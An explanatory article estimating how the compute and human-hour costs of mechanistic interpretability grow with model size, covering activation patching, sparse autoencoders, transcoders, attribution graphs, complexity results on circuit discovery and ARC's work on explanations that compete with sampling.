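# What it costs to interpret an AI model as models grow: hand-traced circuits and automated methods

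## What interpreting a model involves, and where the costs arise

Interpreting an AI model means working out how its internal computation produces its behaviour. Developers choose a network's design and training procedure, but they don't write the computation themselves. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its job well, and leaves no record of what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the usual way of assessing a model, which is to check its outputs against reference answers. Such tests are fast and inexpensive, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Looking inside takes more computing, more of researchers' time and slower rounds of experiment, and models keep getting larger. Whether it stays practical depends on how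 fast each of these demands grows and how much of the researchers' work machines can take over.

### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It writes longer text by repeating this step, adding one token each time.

Inside, every token position carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. The length of the list is the model's width, *d*. The list passes through a stack of *L* layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it in two steps:

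h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head at the word "it" may fetch information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, passes each number through a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to width *d*. Each number in the expanded list belongs to one neuron. Because heads and MLPs only add to the stream, its final state is the sum of the starting list and their outputs, so an analyst can examine how much each one contributed.

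The model's weights, or parameters, stay fixed once training ends. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a particular input. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are the model's components, the parts its designers built in.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

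The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each. The network can instead give each concept a direction in the space of activations and let the directions overlap. In the 2022 paper's opening example, five concepts share two dimensions and, when each is rarely active, settle into a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and a reading along either of the far directions gives −0.81. Setting negative readings to zero removes the −0.81, and a small threshold removes the 0.31. The scheme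 works while concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because the errors add up when many are. Large models have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable concept or function. A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole task, defined by a set of example prompts, while others look for the circuit behind the answer to one prompt. The two approaches take different amounts of work and support different claims.

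### Patching, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Activation patching uses two prompts to measure how much a chosen activation matters to a model's answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The analyst runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt as a baseline. In a third run, the analyst uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the output of one attention head with the stored value. If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", that head carries information about which landmark the prompt named.

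Copying activations from the working prompt into the altered one shows which are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows which ones the behaviour needs (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). In both directions, patching exposes only what differs between the two prompts, so someone has to choose the pair with care. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. Swapping activations between them can locate what separates "Paris" from "Rome", but it doesn't show how the model determined that the answer is a city.

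Patching works on whatever parts the analyst already has, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies new ones. An SAE is a small network that takes the list of activations at one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few active features. Its training balances a penalty for rebuilding the list badly against a penalty for using too many features. The result is a feature dictionary, usually several times longer than the model is wide. For example, a small dictionary may have a single feature that fires on the word "bank" whether the sentence is about money or rivers, while a larger one may have separate features for an investment bank and a river bank.

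An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how an MLP turned one state into the next. A transcoder addresses this by taking an MLP layer's input and approximating its output, also through a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe one such feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it would directly activate the feature, and the highest-scoring tokens included fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". The feature appears to fire on Polish surnames.

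Transcoders also make connections cheaper to study. At a given token position, the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one is a product:

influence = (activation of the earlier feature on this prompt) × (a fixed connection strength)

The connection strength depends only on weights, so an analyst can compute it once and reuse it for every prompt. SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection strength, so the analyst must work out the link again for each input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also lets each feature write to all later layers, which shortens the chains an analyst has to follow.

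### The stages of an analysis

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into decomposition, description and validation. Researchers who study circuits also trace how the parts interact. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the whole sequence in an overview of circuit research on the website Neuronpedia. In their example, Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, receives the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

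The analyst first splits the model into parts, here transcoder features. They then look at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, and the tokens it makes more likely, to suggest a label such as "Texas" or "say Austin". Next, they trace which active features influenced which others. In this case, one path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin. A diagram of such influences for one prompt is called an attribution graph.

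So far the account is a hypothesis based on the transcoder, which only imitates the model's MLPs. To test it, the analyst intervenes on the model itself, for instance by suppressing the "Texas" features and checking whether "Austin" becomes less likely. The goal is a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model computes. When a prediction fails, the analyst revises the labels or the way the model was split, then tests again. The order of these steps varies, and many analysts trace first and label only the features that appear in the trace.

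### Five costs

Each stage costs something, and the costs do not all fall due at the same time.

| Cost | What it pays for | Computing or human hours | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Training a feature dictionary for the model | Mostly computing, with engineers' hours for tuning | Once per model |
| Labelling | A description of each neuron or feature | Human hours, or computing if a language model writes the labels | Once per feature |
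| Per-question analysis | An account of one behaviour or one prompt | Computing for the runs, human hours for reading the results | Every question |
| Checking | Interventions that test the account | Some computing, mostly human hours | Every account |
| Repetition | The same work again, less whatever carries over | Both | Every new model version |

For one version of a model, then:

total = set-up + labelling + (number of questions) × (per-question analysis + checking)

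Set-up can take a lot of compute because dictionaries usually need a separate network for each layer, typically with more parameters than the model has at that layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) justifies the compute for a cross-layer transcoder by spreading it over many later analyses. The fewer questions there are to answer, the weaker that justification is. Someone with a single question can skip the dictionary and patch attention heads and MLP layers directly, but each of those parts plays many unrelated roles.

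Labelling time grows with the number of features in the dictionary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one transcoder per layer, each with 163,840 features. At a minute per feature, a person would need about 2,700 hours to label a single layer. This is why researchers are interested in automated labelling, in which a language model writes and scores the descriptions, and in labelling features only when they are needed.

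The work needed to answer a question about a model depends on how general the answer has to be. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but to find the model's method for adding any two numbers, someone has to compare graphs from many related prompts.

Checking hypotheses is the step analysts are most tempted to cut. Each hypothesis may need its own experiment, and Sharkey and colleagues blame the time and mental effort this takes for the field's habit of treating hypotheses as conclusions.

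Nobody yet knows how much interpretation work must be repeated for each new model. If separately trained models converge on the same internal representations, labels and circuits found in one may carry over to the next. Barez and colleagues find better support for a weaker claim, that models share broad algorithms and recurring patterns but encode them differently. If so, much of the detailed work must be redone for each version.

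### What "size" means

People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. For interpretation that figure hides several quantities which drive different costs.

Depth and width are two of them. Leaving aside the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, a standard transformer's parameter count grows roughly as *L* × *d*². A CLT grows differently, because each layer's features need a separate set of output weights for every layer they write to. With *e* features per unit of width, Barez and colleagues give its parameter count as

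½ × *e* × *d*² × (*L*² + 3*L*)

By the rough formula, a model with 20 layers and a width of 8,000 has as many parameters as one with 80 layers and a width of 4,000. At the same *e*, however, the deeper model needs a CLT about 3.6 times as large. Ordinary one-layer transcoders would be the same size for both models.

Mixture-of-experts models add another distinction, between total parameters and active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. Each expert layer holds many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. Running a model takes roughly two FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) per active parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes about as much compute to run, and to patch, as an ordinary model with 10 billion. An analyst who wants to explain all the experts still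 has to account for all 100 billion parameters.

Prompt length adds to the work independently of these factors. In a model with 40 layers of 32 heads, patching every head at every position of a 20-token prompt takes 25,600 runs. Doubling the prompt doubles the number of runs and roughly doubles the work in each, so total computation increases about fourfold. This is one reason researchers use attribution patching, a fast estimate made from gradients. Longer prompts also produce larger graphs. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, which for 20 tokens means about 2,000 features and up to two million pairs that might be connected. Long outputs are also difficult to explain because most circuit methods explain the choice of one token. A 500-token answer contains 500 such choices, and explaining each of them would still not explain the answer's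 overall plan.

The compute needed to monitor a model grows with how much the model is used, because a monitor that reads activations has to run on every token it covers. A linear probe, a small classifier that detects one property, needs the least compute. At a width of 4,000, it takes about 4,000 multiplications per token. An SAE with 32 features per unit of width takes 512 million per token just to find which features are active. The difference hardly matters for a study of a few thousand prompts, but a service that handles billions of tokens a day incurs it on every token.

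## What theory says about the cost of a full explanation

The simplest argument that interpretation gets harder with size is that larger models have far more possible circuits. If a circuit is a subset of a model's connections, a model with *E* connections has 2^*E* candidate circuits. A model with 1,000 connections has about 10³⁰¹, and each added connection doubles the number.

A search through a huge number of candidates can still be fast. There can be an enormous number of routes between two cities, yet navigation software finds the shortest almost at once because it can rule out most routes without examining them. How long it takes to find circuits depends on whether a search can rule out most candidates in a similar way.

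### Which searches are hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in MLPs, treating each neuron as a separate unit. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results also bear on neuron-by-neuron searches in language models. In one version of the problem, the analyst has a network, one input and a size limit *u*, and must find at most *u* neurons that still produce the network's output on that input when all the others are removed. This problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved it for every network, in time that grows only as a power of the network's size, would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

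Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a mismatch on all of those inputs. Some other tasks are easy.

| What the analyst asks for | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| At most *k* neurons that, when patched, carry one input's output over to others | NP-complete | NP-hard |
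| A circuit with one known neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Neurons that fire strongly on one set of inputs and weakly on another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

Finding a circuit is hard even when the search is limited to small ones. A network of 10,000 neurons has nearly 3 × 10³³ subsets of ten, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no general method can limit the explosive growth in computation to the size of the circuit or to the depth of the network, so the search remains hard in shallow networks too. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one proportionally as close to the smallest as the analyst likes, even if it is allowed occasional errors.

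The quasi-minimal circuit, in the third row of the table, is the useful exception. Every neuron in a minimal circuit is needed. In a quasi-minimal circuit, only one neuron, called the breaking point, is guaranteed to be needed, which makes the circuit easy to find. The analyst starts with the whole network and deletes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron deleted is the breaking point, and the circuit consists of that neuron and all those still remaining. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may include any number of neurons that contribute nothing.

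Some practical search algorithms work similarly, deleting a component whenever its removal barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why such algorithms find anything at all and why the circuits they return often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

These results don't establish how much computation it takes to explain a trained network. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and proving it requires only that some networks encode a hard problem. Training may never produce those networks. Software also solves many large instances of NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the versions of these problems for known inputs can be translated into satisfiability, a logic problem with well-developed solvers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes another approach, automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

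Training might also produce networks that are unusually easy to search, for instance if neurons become more interpretable as models grow. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far points against it, because different search methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour. That evidence is suggestive at best, since poor search methods would produce the same disagreement, and so would searching over neurons when the model computes with features.

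### How long a complete account would be

Even if the search for an explanation were perfect, someone would still have to read the result. One way to estimate its length is from how much the model knows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used controlled datasets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that language models can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based partly on a later estimate of about 3.6.

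Converting bits into reading time takes two further assumptions, neither of them a measurement. Suppose that each written word conveys 10 bits of knowledge, and that a reader manages 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, or 30 million words. For a model with a trillion parameters:

10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits

2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10 bits per word = 200 billion words

200 billion words ÷ 30 million words a year ≈ 6,700 person-years

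With 2 bits per parameter and 20 bits per word, the estimate falls to about 3,300 person-years. With 4 bits per parameter and 5 bits per word, it rises to about 27,000. The total is proportional to the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model would take 47 person-years at the central values.

The calculation could be too high, because 2 bits is a capacity that a given model may not fill. It could also be too low, because it covers only facts and not the procedures a model uses to combine them, and because checking an explanation takes longer than reading it.

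But hardly anyone needs such a document. An engineer can explain how a search engine works without reciting the pages it indexes, and an analyst can similarly describe how a model looks up capital cities without listing the capitals. Most questions concern one behaviour, and most of the information stored in the model is irrelevant to the answer.

A complete description can also be much shorter than the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on automatic explanations of neural networks, gives the example of AlphaZero in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle be enough to reproduce every weight. But anyone who used that description would have to repeat the whole training run, and would still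 not know why the network prefers one move to another. The post suggests that a useful explanation may be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. A short explanation can therefore take more computing to use than a longer one.

### Explanations that compete with sampling

ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations. In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it to predict what the network does. The standard of success is random sampling. To estimate a model's average output, or how often it does something dangerous, one can run it on *N* random inputs and take the average. The expected squared error is

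error = (variance of the output) ÷ *N*

and the cost is *N* runs. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every network, some explanation no longer than roughly the size of the weights lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same computing time. The algorithm must be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also had to close a loophole, since an explanation could simply state the average. The full conjecture therefore requires good answers across a range of randomly chosen questions.

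A method that matches sampling would matter most for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe. An algorithm that used the three-condition structure could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

Another version of the conjecture also covers the time needed to find the explanation: an "explaining" algorithm follows the training run and builds the explanation alongside the weights, in time proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, training and interpreting a model would take twice the compute of training alone, at every model size.

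The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input. Their method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the means of the activations, the correlations between them and higher-order statistics, layer by layer. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the advantage was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

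Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers prizes for better ones. A contestant's post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026), concludes that sampling still does better at the size used in the first phase, 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Another participant replied with a comparison, across network sizes, between sampling and a simple analytic method that tracks only means and correlations. The table gives the analytic method's typical error divided by sampling's error with the same number of FLOPs, so values below 1 mean the analytic method is more accurate.

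| Width | 4 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 3.24 | 2.42 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The analytic method works better on wider networks and worse on deeper ones, so a larger network may be easier or harder depending on its shape. The comparison with sampling also depends on the compute budget. At the contest's network size, the two methods perform about equally well in this table, where each uses the equivalent of 512 runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* puts the first phase's budget at 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per network, enough for about 65,000 runs. Sampling keeps improving as the budget grows, but the simple analytic method stops at a fixed error, which is why *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), another participant's review, puts the analytic method's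 error at about 40 times that of plain sampling. Refined forms of sampling lead the entries with published methods, but the teams with the best scores have not described theirs.

Trained networks are much harder to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) reports on recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and were trained to find the position of the second-largest.

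The smallest model has 10 parameters. Its output is made up of linear pieces, and ARC's researchers worked through them to predict an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The prediction took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The researchers also counted the facts about the weights that they had to check, which came to about 40 bits. They define an explanation as complete when this total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights, and they judge that theirs plausibly qualifies.

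The researchers used approximate symmetries to roughly match sampling on the next network, which has 32 parameters, and believe they more or less understand it. They could not do the same for the network with 432 parameters. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, which rules out checking each one, and they found clear roles for only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons. ARC would count matching sampling on this network as "a major research breakthrough". The 32-parameter network is the largest trained network in the series that anyone at ARC claims to understand, and a trillion-parameter model has about 30 billion times as many parameters.

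### What failure would imply

If an algorithm given an explanation of a network still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the explanation is missing part of the network's structure. It is harder to say what to conclude if nobody ever succeeds on trained networks of useful size. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates the programme's two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was in the first place, which he thinks is less likely than not.

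If the first bet fails, some behaviours have no explanation that improves on running the model, and testing is the best anyone can do. If only the second fails, explanations exist but require more and more resources relative to training as models grow, and better automation would only delay the problem.

Cryptography offers one reason to worry about the second bet. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. This is one reason ARC wants to record structure while training creates it. Whoever trains the model would have to do that work, and repeat it for every new training run. ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step. One ARC researcher,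 giving a personal view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writes that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. Narrower work, such as tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, could continue even if ARC failed, because it depends on neither bet.

As a rule of thumb, reading a complete written account of the facts stored in a model would take about seven person-years per billion parameters, with a range of three to 27 under the assumptions above. This estimate applies only to complete accounts, and sets no minimum for answering a single question or for an explanation that only a machine has to process.

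## How many hours people have needed to trace circuits

Explaining one behaviour takes far less work than reading a complete account of a model, but researchers seldom record how much work it takes. Papers on circuits describe the components that matter and the tests that support the account. They usually include little about labour beyond a list of authors and perhaps a passing remark. This is enough information for a rough estimate of the hours per short prompt, but not enough to measure how those hours grow with model size.

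### Tracing by hand before 2025

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences about two people, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads across 12 layers. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In sentences of this kind, the model rates the correct name above the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

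The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one attention head passes to chosen later parts of the model. They started with three heads that copy a name into the answer, looked for the heads that control which name those three attend to, and kept working backwards in the same way. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the copying heads output the remaining name.

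This circuit includes 18 per cent of the model's heads, but only 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position. The researchers did not analyse the MLPs, although disabling every MLP after the first destroys the behaviour. Some backup heads take over the copying only when the usual heads are disabled, so removing a part changes the circuit under study. The circuit also failed the hardest tests of whether it contains everything the model uses for the task. The paper has five authors and does not report how many hours they worked.

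Google DeepMind's Chinchilla is about 600 times as large, with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads in 80 layers. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, an ability that smaller models in the same family lack. On a standard test, the full model picked the right letter 68 per cent of the time. A version with 7 billion parameters managed 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so the researchers could not have studied the behaviour in that smaller model.

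Finding the important components was manageable, since one run per prompt shows how much each head and MLP contributes directly to the answer. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) made up 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. But these components are only the last stage of the circuit, and the paper does little more than sketch the earlier stages.

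The team had less success explaining what the components do. They concentrated on a group of heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer, and guessed that these heads use a feature meaning "the nth item in a list". To test this, they replaced the labels A, B, C and D with random capital letters, and a simplified version of the heads based on the guess recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used numbers as labels, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

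Neel Nanda, one of the Chinchilla study's seven authors but not a main contributor, called the work "a many month manual slog" and the infrastructure "a massive infra pain". He guessed that the meaning of such heads is messy in models of every size, and concluded that researchers could study the problem on small models, where experiments run much faster. If he is right, the model's size made the study slower and more awkward but didn't make the heads harder to understand. Comparing the two studies can't confirm this, because they cover different tasks, trace different amounts of the circuit and include no record of hours worked.

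### How an attribution graph works

Both studies used whole heads and MLPs as their units, and people had to plan each round of experiments. Attribution graphs use features instead, and software computes all the connections between them. Ameisen and colleagues developed the current form of the method at Anthropic, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

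The procedure starts by running the model on the prompt as usual. The software records the attention patterns, the numbers that set how much information each position takes from each earlier one, and holds them fixed. It does the same with the scaling factors that keep activations within a normal range. Attention is complicated mainly because its patterns change with the input, so once they are fixed, a head multiplies its input by constant weights.

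The software then replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's output never quite matches the MLPs' output, so the software adds the difference back as a constant. These corrections are called error nodes, and there is one for every layer and token position. With them, the altered model produces exactly the same output as the original on this one prompt.

What remains between one feature and the next is linear. The input to a feature *t* is a plain sum over everything earlier:

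input to *t* = sum over all *s* of (activation of *s*) × (strength of all routes from *s* to *t*)

Features add to a later feature's input directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. Tokens and error nodes contribute in a similar way. Suppose a "say DAG" feature receives 4 from features that promote the letter D, 3 from features that promote A and 1 from error nodes. The D features supply half of its total input of 8, and the method cannot explain the eighth that comes from error nodes.

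To find these contributions, the software starts at one feature and runs a backward pass, the same kind of calculation that produces gradients in training. A single pass gives the contribution of every earlier feature, token and error node to that feature. The software repeats this for each active feature to build a graph whose nodes are features, tokens, error nodes and possible outputs.

Nobody can read the full graph, so the next step is pruning. The software scores each node by its total influence on the output over routes of any length. Let *A* be the table of connection strengths, ignoring signs and scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. *A* then covers routes of one step, *A*² covers routes of two steps, and so on:

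*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98 per cent of what is left. This usually cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of connections about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt at several settings. Completeness here is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

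| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The figure of 55 nodes is low, since pruned graphs in the same study often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The count also depends on the model and its feature dictionary. In *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, Birardi, an independent researcher, kept the same 80 per cent of influence on Gemma-2 2B and still had 4,000 to 6,000 features.

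A person then labels the features and groups those that play the same role into supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features fire on the word "Digital", each in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the analyst treats the three as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that language models can now do much of this work.

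People leave most of a graph unlabelled. In 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2 2B, annotators grouped an average of 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes. The pruning setting that Patel and colleagues used for the comparison leaves about 585 features in a graph, so the annotators grouped roughly 6 per cent of them.

The last step is to test the explanation on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" supernode and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

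A result like that is convincing because the prediction concerns the model's output. Other parts of the test are weaker. The effect of one feature on the next often follows from the way the researchers intervene, so only the later effects provide evidence. They also often have to push features well below zero to see a change, and they usually report the layer at which the effect is largest. In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. The predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers on, but much less accurate further away.

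### How the computing grows

According to Ameisen and colleagues, the cost of a graph is linear in the number of active features, and backward passes account for most of it. A formula for the total follows from this. Let *n* be the number of tokens in the prompt, *a* the average number of active features per token, and *P* the number of parameters the model uses per token. The full graph has about *a* × *n* features, each of which needs its own backward pass. Leaving aside the work of comparing positions with one another, which matters only for long prompts, a pass takes at most about 2 × *P* × *n* FLOPs. So:

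full graph ≈ (*a* × *n*) × (2 × *P* × *n*) = 2 × *a* × *P* × *n*²

As with patching every head at every position, doubling the prompt length raises the total fourfold.

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also use an adaptive version. The software begins at the output, computes the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, updates its estimate of which nodes matter, and stops after a set number. With a cap of *K* nodes:

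capped graph ≈ 2 × *K* × *P* × *n*

This grows linearly with prompt length. The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters and 235 active features per token, on one H100 GPU running at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, about half its peak speed.

| Prompt length | Full graph | Capped at 1,000 features | Share of features explored under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 4 seconds | 1 second | 21% |
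| 200 tokens | 6 minutes | 8 seconds | 2% |
| 2,000 tokens | 10 hours | 80 seconds | 0.2% |
| 20,000 tokens | 1,000 hours | 13 minutes | 0.02% |

The cap reduces computation by leaving most of the graph unexplored. This does little harm if a few features account for most of the influence, but nobody has established whether they do in long prompts. In their Neuronpedia overview, Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether graphs for long prompts depend on a few token positions or spread the computation over many.

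Real software runs much slower than these ideal speeds. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, reports that a graph capped at 1,000 nodes took an average of 46 minutes for FLUX.1[dev] and 23 minutes for SD3.5-medium on one A100, an older GPU. These times do not carry over directly to language models. Ameisen and colleagues limited their own evaluation to 260 prompts because graphs took a lot of compute to generate.

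Model size affects the formula through *P* and possibly through *a*. If *a* stays the same, ten times the parameters means ten times the computing. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, *a* was 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of that difference comes from how strongly researchers choose to discourage active features during training. If models grow deeper and wider at the same rate, the parameter count grows as the cube of the depth, so a model with ten times the parameters has 2.15 times the layers. If *a* also rises in proportion to the number of layers, a full graph takes about 22 times the computing. With a cap, the factor stays at ten, but the software explores a smaller share of the graph.

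Much of the computing used to trace one token of a long output can be reused for the others. Information in a language model flows only forwards through the text, so the connections among earlier tokens stay the same whichever later token the analyst wants to explain. A full graph for the last token of an answer already contains nearly all the connections behind the other tokens. Reusing the graph saves the analyst much less work, because different features matter for each token and the analyst has to interpret them.

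For prompts of a few dozen tokens, then, the computing for each graph is a minor expense next to the analyst's time. (Training the transcoder costs far more, but only once per model.)

### How long people take to read a graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give the most detailed account of how long circuit tracing takes a person. They write that when the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the same research for a general audience, gives the time as "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Birardi quotes a Neuronpedia podcast that gives a figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer.

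Patel and colleagues also say that fully annotating a graph takes one to two hours, but they cite the Haiku study for this figure, so it adds no new evidence. The remaining estimates come from people who built the tools or work closely with those who did, and none is based on published time records. These estimates agree well enough to be useful as an order of magnitude for the time an expert needs.

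Newcomers take longer. Birardi spent several days on a first pass through the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, printing out the activations and annotating them by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to master.

Most attempts also fail. The Haiku researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, while adding that this is hard to quantify precisely. So the hours spent on a successful graph understate the cost of getting one. If an analyst spends *s* hours on each success and *f* hours on each failure, and a share *p* of attempts succeeds, then:

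hours per successful explanation = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If *p* is one quarter, this equals *s* + 3*f*, since there are three failures for every success. Nobody has published a figure for *f*. An analyst might see within ten minutes that a graph is hopeless, or might work on it for as long as on a good one.

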